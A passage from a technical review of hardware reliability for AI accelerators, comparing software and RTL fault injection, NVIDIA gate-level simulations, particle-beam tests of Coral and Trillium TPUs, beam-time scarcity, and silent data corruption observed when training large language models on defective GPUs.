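In software, DeiT-T looked almost four times as vulnerable as MobileNetV2, but at RTL it was slightly less vulnerable. DeiT-T and DeiT-S, the only transformers in the table, account for much of the average gap. Without them, the software figure would be about three times the RTL figure. Of the 45 pairs of models, seven changed order between the two methods, though a few of those differences are tiny.

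The software column lists PVFs and the RTL column lists AVFs for the array, so only the RTL figures include flips that disappear before they reach PyTorch, for example because the array multiplies the wrong weight by zero. MobileNetV2's AVF is 1%. If half of all flips in the array reached the layer's output, 2% of those would be critical, which is close to the 2.67% measured in software. A lower AVF therefore doesn't prove that software injection is wrong.

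The change in order is harder to explain. If the errors that leave the array had the same effect as those injected in PyTorch, 63% of flips would have to reach the output for GoogLeNet but only 9% for DeiT-T. That is a wide range for one array, so the errors themselves probably differ too. A flip in the array damages part of one tile, while a wrong value in PyTorch affects everything later computed from it.

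The sets of possible faults also differ. Tonetto and colleagues injected RTL faults only into the array, leaving out the processor, the array's local memory and the circuits that feed the array. A software flip in a stored weight resembles a memory fault, which the RTL experiment excluded. The 0.55% is therefore the vulnerability of the array alone, and the whole chip could be more or less vulnerable.

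AVF is measured per fault, so it doesn't account for how many faults occur while a model runs. ResNeXt32 has one-ninth the AVF of MobileNetV2 but 25 times as many parameters. If it keeps the array busy more than nine times as long for each picture, the additional particle strikes will cause it to make more wrong predictions per picture than MobileNetV2.

Software injectors also tend to give every weight and activation the same chance of corruption, which real hardware does not. In *Thales*, Tyagi and colleagues estimate the chance that a fault lands on a particular variable by multiplying three shares:

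p = (layer's share of the running time) × (share of flip-flops that hold this type of variable) × (1 / number of such variables in the layer)

Suppose a layer takes 20% of the running time and has 100,000 weights, and weights occupy 31% of the flip-flops. About 6 in every 10 million faults then hit any given weight. In two small digit classifiers, variables in the last layer were about a hundred times less likely to be hit than those in earlier layers, because the last layer finishes so quickly. The study also counted crashes from control faults, and by its measure software injection was too optimistic, the opposite of ENFOR-SA's result.

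### Rankings on a simulated GPU

Rankings changed more often in the GPU experiments by Yang and colleagues, where the simulator and NVBitFI ranked 23 of 55 pairs of programs (42%) in opposite orders. Random ranking would reverse about 50%. Comparing the 23 kernels that make up these programs gave almost the same result, with 109 of 253 pairs reversed.

Yang and colleagues then tried to compare similar kinds of faults. When they counted only register faults in the simulator, 23 pairs were still reversed. When they compared cache faults with flips in values the program had just loaded from memory, 32 of the 55 pairs were reversed. With only 11 programs, that result is indistinguishable from chance.

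Much of the disagreement comes from storage that a program does not use. For registers and shared memory, the AVF is

AVF = (failure rate for faults in the part in use) × (share of the structure in use)

If 40% of flips in active registers cause a failure but the program uses only 5% of the register file, the AVF is 2%. One of the programs, LUD, silently produced wrong results after 74% of software injections, but hardly ever in the simulator. HotSpot looked much safer than LUD in software injection but more vulnerable in simulation, partly because it uses more of the chip.

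In all 40 pairs where one kernel had both a lower SVF and lower resource use, it also had a lower AVF. Resource use is easy to measure without injecting faults, so it may serve as a quick check on a software ranking. When the kernel with the lower SVF uses more resources, there is little reason to trust the software ranking.

Software injection can also make a protection look more effective than it is. Yang and colleagues ran three copies of every thread and took a majority vote. When they injected faults with NVBitFI, silent errors practically disappeared. In the simulator, some remained, and two kernels were more vulnerable than they had been without protection. Running three copies also triples the time during which particles can strike.

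The rankings come from a simulated GPU without error-correcting codes, which protect most of the on-chip memory in real GPUs. The programs come mainly from scientific computing, data mining and image processing, so the 42% may not hold for neural networks. For the ten classifiers that Tonetto and colleagues tested, the figure was 16%.

### What a broken GPU writes to memory

Realistic software injection requires knowing what wrong numbers a fault in a commercial chip produces. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) could study this in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* because they did the work at NVIDIA, using a gate-level model of one of its data-centre GPUs. They wrote 63 small test programs, each performing one operation, such as addition or matrix multiplication, in one number format. In each simulation they fixed one wire at 0 or 1 and compared the output memory with that of the fault-free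 "golden" run.

The campaign used more than three million simulator-hours, or over 340 years on one machine. To save time, the researchers first removed faults that a test program could not trigger. For one program, this left 1,507 of 6,925 faults. The simulations produced about 25,000 cases of silent data corruption and 28,000 crashes, hangs or error reports.

The 25,000 silent cases contained about 600 million wrong values:

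| Wrong value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.68% |
| An ordinary number with one or more flipped bits | 48.31% |
| Infinity or "not a number" (NaN) | 1.01% |

Faults in control circuits mostly produced zeros and often corrupted between 20% and 75% of the affected core's output. Faults in arithmetic circuits usually corrupted far fewer values. Because the table counts values rather than faults, a single control fault that wipes out a large block counts as much as thousands of small errors, so the table doesn't show that half of all faults produce zeros.

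The zeros also depend partly on the set-up. The output memory contained zeros at the start, so if a control fault stopped a thread from running, that thread's result remained zero. Frameworks such as PyTorch reuse memory, so in a real network the same fault might leave behind a result from an earlier calculation. An injector that always writes zeros would then put the wrong values in the correct locations.

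The 1.01% matters because many training programs check for infinities and NaNs to detect problems. Tung and colleagues conclude that such checks may catch only a small part of silent corruption. A check would probably miss a single wrong value, but each case of silent corruption contained 24,000 wrong values on average, and one NaN is enough to trigger an alarm. A very large number can also become infinity a few layers later. The share of faults that a check detects could therefore be well above 1%.

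### What this means for random bit flips

Single-bit flips made up less than 40% of the corruptions in which the wrong value was still an ordinary number. They therefore account for less than a fifth of all wrong values, yet most of the software experiments described so far inject only single-bit flips. Tung and colleagues contrast this low share with a study of Alibaba's processors, in which 72 to 98% of corruptions were single-bit flips.

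The flips were also uneven across bits, with the lowest bits flipping most often and the exponent bits least. Tung and colleagues attribute this to the simpler circuits that handle exponents. An injector that chooses one of 32 bits at random hits the exponent a quarter of the time. Since flips in the highest exponent bit cause most of the harm in software experiments, such an injector might seem to exaggerate the danger.

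Random single-bit flips could just as well understate the damage from real faults as overstate it, because real faults corrupt many numbers together and often flip several bits in each. Suppose a corrupted 32-bit number has eight flipped bits on average, so that a typical position flips 25% of the time. Even if the highest exponent bit flips only a fifth as often, it flips in 5% of corrupted numbers, compared with 3.1% under random single flips.

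The errors also tended to be regularly spaced. GPU threads run in groups of 32, and errors often recurred every 2, 4, 8 or 16 positions within a group, depending on the faulty circuit and the number format. This happens because threads share circuits, so one broken circuit damages the results of several threads at regular intervals. An injector that picks positions independently does not reproduce this spacing.

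Tung and colleagues propose a template for software injectors that reproduces all of this:

1. Lay the output tensor out as one long row and cut it into chunks that match the repeating pattern.
2. Choose the error statistics measured for the same operation, number format and faulty hardware unit.
3. For the corrupted positions in each chunk, draw an outcome at random from those statistics: zero, NaN, infinity or flipped bits.
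4. If the outcome is flipped bits, draw their number and positions from the measured distributions.

A PyTorch hook could do this almost as quickly as it flips a single bit. The slow gate-level simulation has to run only once for each chip, and anyone with the statistics can then use them on any network.

Tung and colleagues did not test the template on a neural network, and they simulated only wires stuck at 0 or 1. They argue that late signals and unwanted connections between wires would spread along the same paths and cause similar errors, which is plausible but was not tested in their simulations. The stripes probably appear because a permanent fault acts each time the circuit is used. A particle strike would cause fewer errors, so the template suits permanent defects better than faults caused by radiation.

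The model also contained only two of the GPU's cores, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors, while a full data-centre GPU has more than a hundred. A fault that disables one core ruins half the output in the model but perhaps 1% on the real chip, so anyone who uses the statistics has to rescale them.

### Whose chip can outsiders simulate?

RTL and gate-level simulation both require the chip's design, and makers of commercial AI chips keep their designs secret. Tung and colleagues do not name the GPU they simulated, so nobody outside NVIDIA can repeat the experiment. Masar and colleagues considered AMD's neural network accelerator for FPGAs, but AMD supplies it as finished blocks that users cannot modify to inject faults into the computing units.

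Closed components cause trouble even for people who build their own systems. The Belle II design includes some locked parts from a supplier, which is one reason Sotiropoulos and colleagues could not reliably separate signals that store a bit from those that only carry one. They therefore treated all signals as equally likely to fail.

Outsiders therefore work with open designs such as Gemmini and NVDLA. For GPUs, they can use OpenCores' *FlexGripPlus General Purpose Graphics Processing Unit (GPGPU) core* (2020), an open model based on NVIDIA's G80. The G80 dates from 2006, about a decade before NVIDIA introduced Tensor Cores, which now do most of the arithmetic in neural networks. The 13 error types for defects in GPU scheduling circuits in the previous section come from this model. Microarchitecture simulators cover newer GPUs, but their developers must infer the details from public information.

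Open designs have become much easier to start simulating. The code of ENFOR-SA is public and relies on PyTorch and Verilator, a free simulator. Tonetto and colleagues ran their experiments on one 96-core server and a single GPU, and most campaigns took less than 13 hours. By contrast, Tung and colleagues and the *Thales* researchers used commercial simulation software.

It is less clear how far results from open designs apply to commercial chips. The 8 × 8 array in the ENFOR-SA experiments has 64 units, while the arrays in Google's TPUs have had 16,384 or more. The DLAFI experiments showed that the size of an array and the way it schedules work can change how much harm a fault does. Outsiders often don't have full details of either for a commercial chip.

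## Irradiating real chips

Researchers without a chip's design files can still buy the chip and run a neural network on it in a particle beam. The particles strike every part of the chip, including circuits that its maker keeps secret. An hour in a strong beam delivers as many neutrons as about 100,000 years at sea level. Neutron beams simulate conditions on the ground, while beams of protons and heavier ions (charged atoms) simulate conditions in space.

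### A beam test step by step

1. The researchers mount the board so that the beam hits the chip and as little else as possible. The host computer, which sends the chip its inputs, stands outside the beam or behind shielding.
2. With the beam off, they record the golden run for a fixed set of inputs.
3. They turn the beam on and let the network work through the inputs in a loop. After each input, the host compares the output with the golden run and logs any difference.
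4. Two watchdogs deal with crashes. A program restarts the network if it stops responding, and a remotely controlled power switch reboots the host if that stops responding too.
5. The facility measures the fluence, the total number of particles that have passed through each square centimetre. The researchers count only the particles that arrived while the network was running.

The flux, the number of particles per square centimetre per second, has to be high enough to cause errors within the booked time but low enough that a run rarely has two faults, because two would almost never occur together in nature. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* tested Tesla GPUs with neutrons, keeping the rate below one error per 1,000 runs and testing each network for at least 24 hours. At that rate, only about one faulty run in 2,000 would contain a second, independent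 error.

The right flux can be hard to find. Rech Junior, Malde and colleagues (2022), in *High Energy and Thermal Neutrons Sensitivity of Google Tensor Processing Units*, ran some of their tests at a reactor in Grenoble. They could run only the smallest program in the centre of the beam, and the chips failed permanently after a few hours. So they moved the board about 3 cm to the side, where the flux was over a hundred times lower.

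Time is the other constraint, and Rech (2024), in *Radiation Experiments on AI accelerators*, advises that an experiment should produce useful data at least 90% of the time. Neutrons that arrive while a model is loading or a computer is restarting are wasted, and a GPU can take minutes to boot. His team shields the host computer with boron, but the computer still fails two or three times per session.

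### From a count of errors to a failure rate

The flux was about 3.5 × 10^6 neutrons per cm² per second in several tests at ChipIr, a neutron beamline in England built for testing electronics. Suppose a chip runs there for 24 hours and makes 50 errors:

- fluence = 3.5 × 10^6 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.0 × 10^11 neutrons per cm²
- cross-section = 50 / (3.0 × 10^11) ≈ 1.7 × 10^−10 cm²
- errors per hour at sea level = 1.7 × 10^−10 × 13 ≈ 2.2 × 10^−9
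- failure rate = 2.2 × 10^−9 × 10^9 hours = 2.2 FIT

The cross-section is the area that would produce the chip's error rate if every neutron hitting it caused one error. The value 13 is the standard figure for the number of fast neutrons per cm² per hour at sea level. At 2.2 FIT, a single chip would make an error about once every 50,000 years, and a group of 10,000 chips would make one about every five years.

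Fifty errors leave a good deal of uncertainty. Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, use exact intervals for the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. Applied to the 24-hour example, these give:

| Errors in 24 hours | 95% interval for the count | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
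| 0 | At most 3 | Below 0.13 FIT |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 | 0.07 to 0.5 FIT |
| 50 | 37 to 66 | 1.6 to 2.9 FIT |
| 500 | 457 to 546 | 20 to 24 FIT |

Software injection can test far more faults than a beam because every run contains one. The Tesla study also injected more than 35,000 faults in software. The same number of runs in the beam would have produced fewer than 35 errors. But 50 beam errors are enough to estimate the hourly error rate to within about 30%.

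### Two tests of Google's Coral TPU

Google's Coral Edge TPU is a small accelerator that plugs into a USB port, uses at most 2 watts and calculates with 8-bit integers. Rech Junior and colleagues tested four of them at ChipIr for 241 hours, using a two-metre cable to connect to a Raspberry Pi host. They ran eight versions of image networks and several individual convolutions.

Multiplying their cross-sections by 13 neutrons per hour gives these rates for the four original networks:

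| Network | Task | SDC rate | Critical share of SDCs | Critical SDC rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V4 | Classification | 235 FIT | 0.06% | 0.1 FIT |
| ResNet-50 | Classification | 219 FIT | 0.11% | 0.2 FIT |
| MobileNet V2 | Object detection | 716 FIT | 0.69% | 5 FIT |
| MobileDet | Object detection | 713 FIT | 4.73% | 34 FIT |

The paper's text gives about 270 FIT for ResNet-50, which doesn't match the cross-section in its chart. For detectors, an SDC was critical if it changed the number or class of the objects found, or moved one so far that it overlapped its correct position by less than half. The two detectors had almost the same SDC rate, but MobileDet made critical errors seven times as often.

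The critical rates for the two classifiers are rough because they are based on so few critical errors. Assuming all 16 test programs had equal time in the beam, ResNet-50 produced about 3,600 SDCs, of which four were critical, and Inception V4 produced two critical SDCs. Collecting 50 critical errors from ResNet-50 would have taken about eight days of continuous beam time.

The tests on single convolutions help explain why so few errors mattered. In more than half the cases, a fault corrupted just one number in the output. The next most common pattern was a corrupted rectangular block, the pattern in the later TPU tests by Coelho, Sadati and colleagues. In 91% of SDCs, the wrong value differed from the correct one by exactly 1. A random bit flip in an 8-bit integer changes the value by 1 only one time in eight, so injecting random flips into the output would greatly exaggerate the size of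 these errors.

Rech Junior and colleagues also tested the detectors with slow neutrons, which have much less energy and caused errors about 25 times less often per neutron. The rates in the table exclude these errors because how many slow neutrons naturally reach a chip depends heavily on its surroundings.

Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, used the same chip and beamline to test transformers that classify images. They tested 18 programs for 266 hours, including six complete models. This corresponds to about 29 million years at sea level. (The paper gives 258 billion years, but that is the number of hours.)

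ViT-16, which has 16 attention heads, had 5.3 times the SDC rate of ViT-8, which has eight. It was also more accurate without faults, at 97% compared with 93%. Coelho and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the number of heads rather than their size, because single heads of two different sizes had similar rates. The comparison supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, since ViT-16 also has larger heads and divides the image differently. Three other models with eight heads had about the same rate as ViT-16, so other factors must also affect the rate.

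ViT-8 had 1.7 times the SDC rate of a model that first processed the picture with convolutions. Convolutions overlap, so neighbouring patches share some information, which may help the network recover when one patch is wrong.

The chip does not output the results of individual layers while it runs a whole model. To find the vulnerable parts, Coelho and colleagues ran four pieces of the model separately in the beam and saved the wrong outputs. They then inserted these into the full model in software and checked the final answer. The transformer layer produced the most SDCs, but few of them changed the predicted class. The first step, the patch embedding, turns the picture into a short list of numbers, and 15 to 20% of its SDCs changed the predicted class. This step takes little computation, so running it twice to catch errors would add little to the total.

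In both studies, crashes were much rarer than SDCs, partly because the host, which runs the chip's drivers, was outside the beam. In a real product, neutrons would strike the host as well. On the Tesla GPUs, however, crashes and hangs outnumbered SDCs in every configuration.

### Trillium in a proton beam

In 2025, Google published a radiation test of a much larger chip, Trillium, the sixth generation of its data-centre TPUs. The company wants to know whether satellites could carry such chips. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) describe the test as the first published for a high-performance AI accelerator.

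The team used a beam of protons with an energy of 67 million electronvolts (MeV) at the University of California, Davis. The beam was 8 cm wide, so it covered both the processor and the memory stacked beside it. The chip needed its main heatsink to run at full power, so the team aimed the beam from below, through the case, a smaller heatsink and the circuit board. Passing through these layers reduced the protons' energy and made it vary from one proton to another.

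Three kinds of software ran on the chip: memory tests, calculations that used little memory, and a complete transformer. The last two stopped at the first significant error, so the team could measure the radiation dose needed to cause one. The unit is the rad, and the planned orbit would give a well-shielded chip about 150 rad a year. Dividing 150 by the dose for each kind of event gives the expected number per year:

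| Event | Dose per event | Expected per year in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| SDC while running a complete model | 14.4 to 20 rad | 8 to 10 |
| Memory error that error correction could not repair | 44 rad | 3.4 |
| Host crash caused by its memory | 400 rad | 0.4 |
| Host crash caused by its processor | 450 rad | 0.3 |
| System crash caused by the TPU | 5,000 rad | 0.03 |

At one answer per second, this is roughly one silent error in three million answers. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider that probably acceptable for running a model, but they leave open how it would affect training. Training spreads one calculation over many chips, and 1,000 chips in orbit would together have a silent error about once an hour.

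Radiation also does lasting damage as the dose builds up. The memory began to malfunction after 2,000 rad, nearly three times the 750 rad expected over five years, while the other tests still ran correctly at 15,000 rad. Google's announcement, *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Beals, 2025), calls the chips "surprisingly radiation-hard". The phrase refers to this lasting damage, and the announcement does not give the rate of silent errors. A proton beam also lacks the heavier nuclei found in cosmic rays. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027, which would test the chips in orbit.

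### A classifier that saw only birds

Memon and colleagues tested a complete small computer at a cyclotron in Kraków. Its FPGA held Tensil, an open-source accelerator, and an ordinary processor ran Linux. ResNet-20 repeatedly classified ten pictures, in blocks of 100 inferences. After each block, the program reloaded the FPGA's configuration and the model.

In one block, the first 61 answers were correct and the next 39 were all "bird", although none of the ten pictures showed a bird. The answers kept arriving every 23 to 24 milliseconds, the program reported no error, and the system log contained nothing unusual. A watchdog that only checked whether the system was running would have missed the problem.

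The wrong answers continued until the scheduled reload. The next block failed to run, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reload cleared the fault. The same fault may have stopped the system.

Memon and colleagues count the 39 wrong answers as one event, because counting each answer separately would make the error rate 39 times too high. The fault persisted by itself, which they could see only because the block was long.

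The test produced one other case of wrong answers and seven interruptions. Two interruptions needed only a program restart, four needed a reboot, and one ended after the team stopped the beam and switched the power off and on.

The checker recorded only the predicted class, so it could not detect errors that changed the output values but not the class. Memon and colleagues cite an earlier neutron test of another FPGA accelerator in which 2,886 of 5,985 runs had errors of this kind and only 46 had a wrong class.

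### What the beam reveals and what it hides

A beam strikes schedulers, control circuits, memory and drivers' data alike, in proportion to how often particles hit them in real use. It can therefore cause failures that someone designing a software experiment would be unlikely to inject, such as a system classifying every picture as a bird. The researcher doesn't need to choose a fault model, and the result is a failure rate per hour for the whole system.

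Memon and colleagues could not work out where the fault began or how it spread. The chip had not frozen on its last correct answer, which was "dog". The class scores were not all zero either, because that would have given "airplane", the first class in the list. The remaining possibilities included a corrupted number in the final layer, a stuck adder and skipped instructions.

They also tried to narrow down the location by changing the width of the beam. All nine events occurred with the wider beam, which also covered the memory chip. However, they always used the wider beam second, when the board had already absorbed more radiation. The probability of a result this lopsided by chance ranges from 1.6% to 46%, depending on how they count some unclear events.

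Commercial parts can also hide information about errors. Trillium's memory only reports repaired errors above a threshold set by the supplier, so Google's team could not count them. Each result also applies to only one combination of chip, model and inputs. Rech points out that the team has to repeat the experiment if any of these changes, and that AI models change faster than researchers can test them.

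### Booking a beam

Crocker Nuclear Laboratory, where Google tested Trillium, has charged commercial customers $1,131 per hour since July 2022, according to its *Rates for Cyclotron Beam Time*. Customers pay for at least eight hours a day, including one for tuning the beam. At that price, 24 hours would cost about $27,000, before travel, staff and chips. Prices elsewhere vary widely. The National Academies' *Testing at the Speed of Light* (2018) listed two beams at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, at $1,250 and $6,000 per hour.

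Users who can pay for beam time may still not get it. About 95% of Berkeley Lab's beam time goes to the US Department of Energy and other government agencies, according to the lab's *beam request* page. Other users pay for the hours they book, whether or not they use them. Some proton beams belong to cancer centres. The National Academies found that engineers could usually use these only at weekends, when no patients were being treated. Their report also warned of longer waits for long, continuous sessions, which tests of complex chips often need.

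The shortage is best documented for heavy ions, which matter mainly for electronics used in space. LaBel (2024) counted five suitable sites in the United States. A NASA presentation (Pellish, 2021) cites a 2019 analysis that found a national shortfall of about 5,000 hours a year. Michigan State University has since added capacity at its Facility for Rare Isotope Beams (FRIB). In July 2026, FRIB offered up to 6,000 hours a year but still described a "national shortage" and oversubscribed facilities (FRIB, 2026). According to FRIB's *Heavy-Ion Facilities*, one of its two test stations had no time left that month and would be closed for maintenance until October.

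Beams of very energetic heavy ions, which can pass through a chip's packaging and heatsink, are even scarcer. Waets (2026), in *HEARTS and HEARTS++, the present and future of radiation effects testing*, counts five suitable accelerators in the world. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, gave 17 outside teams a total of 204 hours of beam time in 2025. Its 2026 session is the last before a long shutdown, and a planned replacement would not open to users until 2034.

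To study faults that occur at ground level, researchers need neutrons. *Design, characterization and commissioning of an atmospheric neutron beamline* gives the very limited supply of fast-neutron beams, particularly in Europe, as the reason for building ChipIr. Companies pay to use the beamline and can keep their results private, according to Cazzaniga (2022). Academics apply in two main rounds a year, and successful applicants have to publish. During the Covid-19 pandemic, ChipIr's staff mounted Coral TPUs in the beamline, and researchers in Brazil and Italy ran the tests remotely.

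### Other ways to disturb a real chip

Some physical methods of causing faults don't need a particle accelerator. A short laser pulse can release charge at a chosen spot and moment, which a broad beam cannot do, but the researcher usually has to open the package and expose the silicon. Lowering the supply voltage, or briefly interrupting it, makes signals arrive late and memory cells lose their contents. Reagen and colleagues used low voltage to check Ares. A small coil held close to the chip can also disturb it with an electromagnetic pulse. Security researchers often use these methods to imitate attackers. The methods can show what a particular disturbance does, but not how often faults occur naturally, because the experimenter chooses the disturbance's strength and timing.

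A particle beam also only approximates real operating conditions, because it reproduces only radiation and not years of normal wear. The Coral experiments used a handful of working chips, which probably included none of the roughly one in a thousand devices that have a silent defect. A chip model with an excellent FIT rate in the beam could therefore still produce many wrong results in a large data centre.

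## Training on machines that are really defective

The silent defects that a beam test leaves out already disrupt the largest training runs. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent data corruption (SDC) during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. Google estimated that an SDC event occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

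ByteDance published a newer and more detailed count in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The company added a detector to its own training jobs. The detector runs checks that take little compute on some of the calculations, repeats any calculations that look suspicious and compares the results bit by bit. In 35 million GPU-hours, it confirmed 18 SDC incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the 18 caused a visible training failure, which fits the warning from Tung and colleagues that checks for infinities and NaNs may miss most silent corruption. All the incidents recurred on the same GPUs, so the cause was probably lasting defects rather than particle strikes.

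Meta's six interruptions amount to one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. ByteDance's 18 incidents amount to one per 1.9 million, or one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. But Meta counted only errors that stopped the job, and by that standard ByteDance had about one per 12 million GPU-hours. ByteDance's incidents also fell from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second, as the company removed the faulty GPUs.

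A defective chip can make errors far more often than radiation causes them in a working chip. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about one in a thousand chips in Google's data centres silently corrupts data. Vavelidou and colleagues give the same figure for large operators. Mitra's team also added checks to thousands of training jobs on AI accelerators known to be defective. The median chip produced 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one every 45 days. Neutron beam tests of image networks on the Coral TPU, a very different chip, gave rates of only a few hundred per billion hours.

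### Fifteen defective machines and their healthy partners

Ma and colleagues, from Harvard and Amazon, borrowed 15 defective machines from a cloud provider. Each contained several AI accelerators and had failed the provider's tests, which include stress tests and a short language-model training run with known correct results. Some had been healthy at first and began to fail the tests after use in training.

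The researchers paired each defective machine with a healthy one and trained the same model on both. Two healthy machines can give slightly different results because rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. Here the XLA compiler fixed the order of every operation, so all the healthy machines gave bit-for-bit identical results. Any difference between the paired machines' results was therefore an SDC or a consequence of one.

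Separating the two is difficult. After the first wrong number, later calculations start from different inputs and give different results even if the hardware makes no further mistakes. Ma and colleagues used two methods to stop errors from accumulating:

- **Computation synchronisation** isolates errors in one submodule, meaning the self-attention or feed-forward part of a transformer layer. Both machines run the submodule on the same input, and the healthy machine counts the output values that differ. The program then overwrites the defective machine's output with the correct one before the next submodule starts. It does the same with gradients in the backward pass, the stage of training that works out how to adjust each weight.
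- **Parameter synchronisation** isolates errors in one optimiser step, a single update of all the weights. The defective machine completes the forward and backward passes without correction, and the researchers compare its gradients with the healthy machine's. After the update, the program copies the healthy machine's weights to the defective one, so both begin the next step with the same model.

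Both methods assume that data does not change as it moves between machines. All the machines had passed communication tests, and network checks protected the transfers.

For the second method, the researchers measured the size of the gradient error relative to the correct gradient and took the worst step:

noise = max over steps of ‖g′ − g‖ / ‖g‖

Here g is the healthy machine's gradient, g′ is the defective machine's, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. Six of the 15 machines show how widely the results varied:

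| Machine | Wrong values per billion, attention (forward pass) | Worst gradient noise |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 28.9 million (2.9%) | 5.1% |
| 10 | 4.8 million | 1.0% |
| 1 | 15,500 | 3.7% |
| 14 | 0.06 | 3.7% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0 | Practically 0 |

The median machine computed about two values per billion incorrectly in this part of the model. On machine 9, the wrong values in one backward calculation differed from the correct ones by an average factor of nearly ten trillion. Such a ratio can arise when the correct value is close to zero, and the machine's gradient noise never exceeded 1.7%.

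Errors came in bursts, with long stretches in which the machines agreed completely. Machines 10 and 11 made the most errors in the first few steps, which Ma and colleagues attribute to heavier use of the system as training started.

Pausing the program to measure errors also made them rarer. Machine 14 almost never produced an error when the program paused to compare every submodule, but its gradients were wrong at every step in the second experiment, when the program paused only once per step. Machines 2, 3 and 12 produced errors only in the second experiment. Ma and colleagues explain that the pauses leave the accelerators less busy. The second experiment also used a model with twice as many layers, which may have contributed. Either way, the submodule error rates probably underestimate the rates in normal training.

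### What the errors did to the models

Ma and colleagues then trained models from scratch without correcting any errors. The loss, the measure of prediction error that training is meant to reduce, stayed nearly identical on all the machines, but the weights on the defective machines drifted from those on the healthy ones. Machine 13's weights matched those of its healthy partner exactly for 450 steps, then began to drift rapidly.

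On most of the machines, the weights drifted at similar speeds despite very different error rates. Ma and colleagues conclude that an SDC mainly triggers the drift by pushing training onto a slightly different path, and that training itself then widens the gap. The distance between two sets of weights is therefore a poor measure of harm, since a harmless change such as shuffling the training data can also lead to different weights.

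Fine-tuning, in which an existing model is trained further for a particular task, gave a better measure. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open language model, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On the reading test CosmosQA, the model trained on the healthy machine scored 90.8%, and nearly all the models trained on defective machines scored within one percentage point of that. The defective machines' models that gave different answers from the healthy machine's model did so on about 5 to 6% of questions. Shuffling the training data differently on a healthy machine changed 6.7% of answers.

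One fine-tuning run was an exception. The loss jumped during fine-tuning on several machines and usually recovered, but in this run, on machine 6, it jumped near the end. The resulting model answered every CosmosQA question incorrectly, although the original model had scored 56% before fine-tuning. On the same machine, fine-tuning with a different set of questions produced a good model.

In *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025) used 12 defective machines to find out when silent data corruption (SDC) does serious harm. They varied the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and β₂, which controls how long the sizes of past gradients affect the optimiser's updates. High values of either can make training unstable.

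| Learning rate | β₂ | Worst final loss compared with healthy machine | Machines more than 0.5% worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.95 | +0.17% | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | +0.32% | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.95 | Training diverged on one machine | 5 |
| 0.0005 | 0.999 | +3.08% | 6 |

The healthy machine reached its lowest loss at the highest learning rate, so a team that tunes its settings on working hardware could choose the settings that leave training most exposed to a defect.

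Training was especially fragile during warm-up, the early phase in which the learning rate rises. When Pei and colleagues kept the learning rate of 0.005 but started from a model that a healthy machine had trained for 2,000 steps, the worst final loss was only 0.05% higher than normal.

Model size also mattered. One machine made no errors with the standard model and trained a wider one normally, but produced NaNs with the widest. Even with the NaN steps skipped, that run diverged after 1,500 steps because the gradients had already been growing out of control.

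### Defects that appear only in certain calculations

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance study of 23 defective GPUs. Only a quarter of the defects appeared in tests before the GPUs entered service, while 40% appeared after about a year. The researchers reran the training work that had first raised suspicion. Some GPUs gave a wrong result every time, while the rarest error appeared in about one replay in 100 million.

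Whether a GPU failed depended on the kernel, the number format and the input. Four GPUs made errors in matrix multiplication. Three of them failed with 32-bit numbers on their general arithmetic circuits, but all four gave correct results with both 16-bit formats on their Tensor Cores. In a further test, one of three GPUs gave wrong 32-bit results only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. On two GPUs, adding code to monitor the calculation lowered the error rate, much as Ma and colleagues' pauses had.

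Repeating the same work on the same GPU doesn't always reproduce the error. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on a faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication and repeated that multiplication 920,000 times. Every wrong result was a number close to zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

On another GPU, they traced the errors to a single execution unit that failed only on matrix instructions. The errors usually came in groups of four neighbouring values, repeated at regular intervals across the output. Tung and colleagues found similar regular spacing when they simulated broken wires.

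Lei and colleagues describe the faults of eight defective machines. Only one fault, in a GPU's main memory, flipped single bits, which is the standard assumption in software fault injection. Error-correcting memory should have caught it but did not. The other seven faults occurred during calculations.

### Injecting a lasting fault into training

In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi and colleagues used software to reproduce lasting hardware defects. They injected more than 6,000 error patterns from their RTL simulations of the H100 while training two versions of GPT-2, with 124 million and 355 million parameters. In each run, they used 16 GPUs and treated one as defective. They carried out 7,664 complete training runs, far more than anyone could on borrowed defective machines.

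The defect corrupts something in a given training step with probability r. At r = 1 it acts in every step, and at r = 0.001 it acts in about one step per thousand. Each time, the program picks a layer at random and corrupts the layer's output, the gradient that the layer passes back to the previous layer, or the gradient for the layer's weights.

The researchers judged each finished model by its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text. Fault-free runs varied by up to 1%, so they treated anything within 1% of normal as unchanged. For the smaller model, the outcomes were:

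| Number format | Unchanged | Changed by more than 1% | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16-bit, five exponent bits) | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

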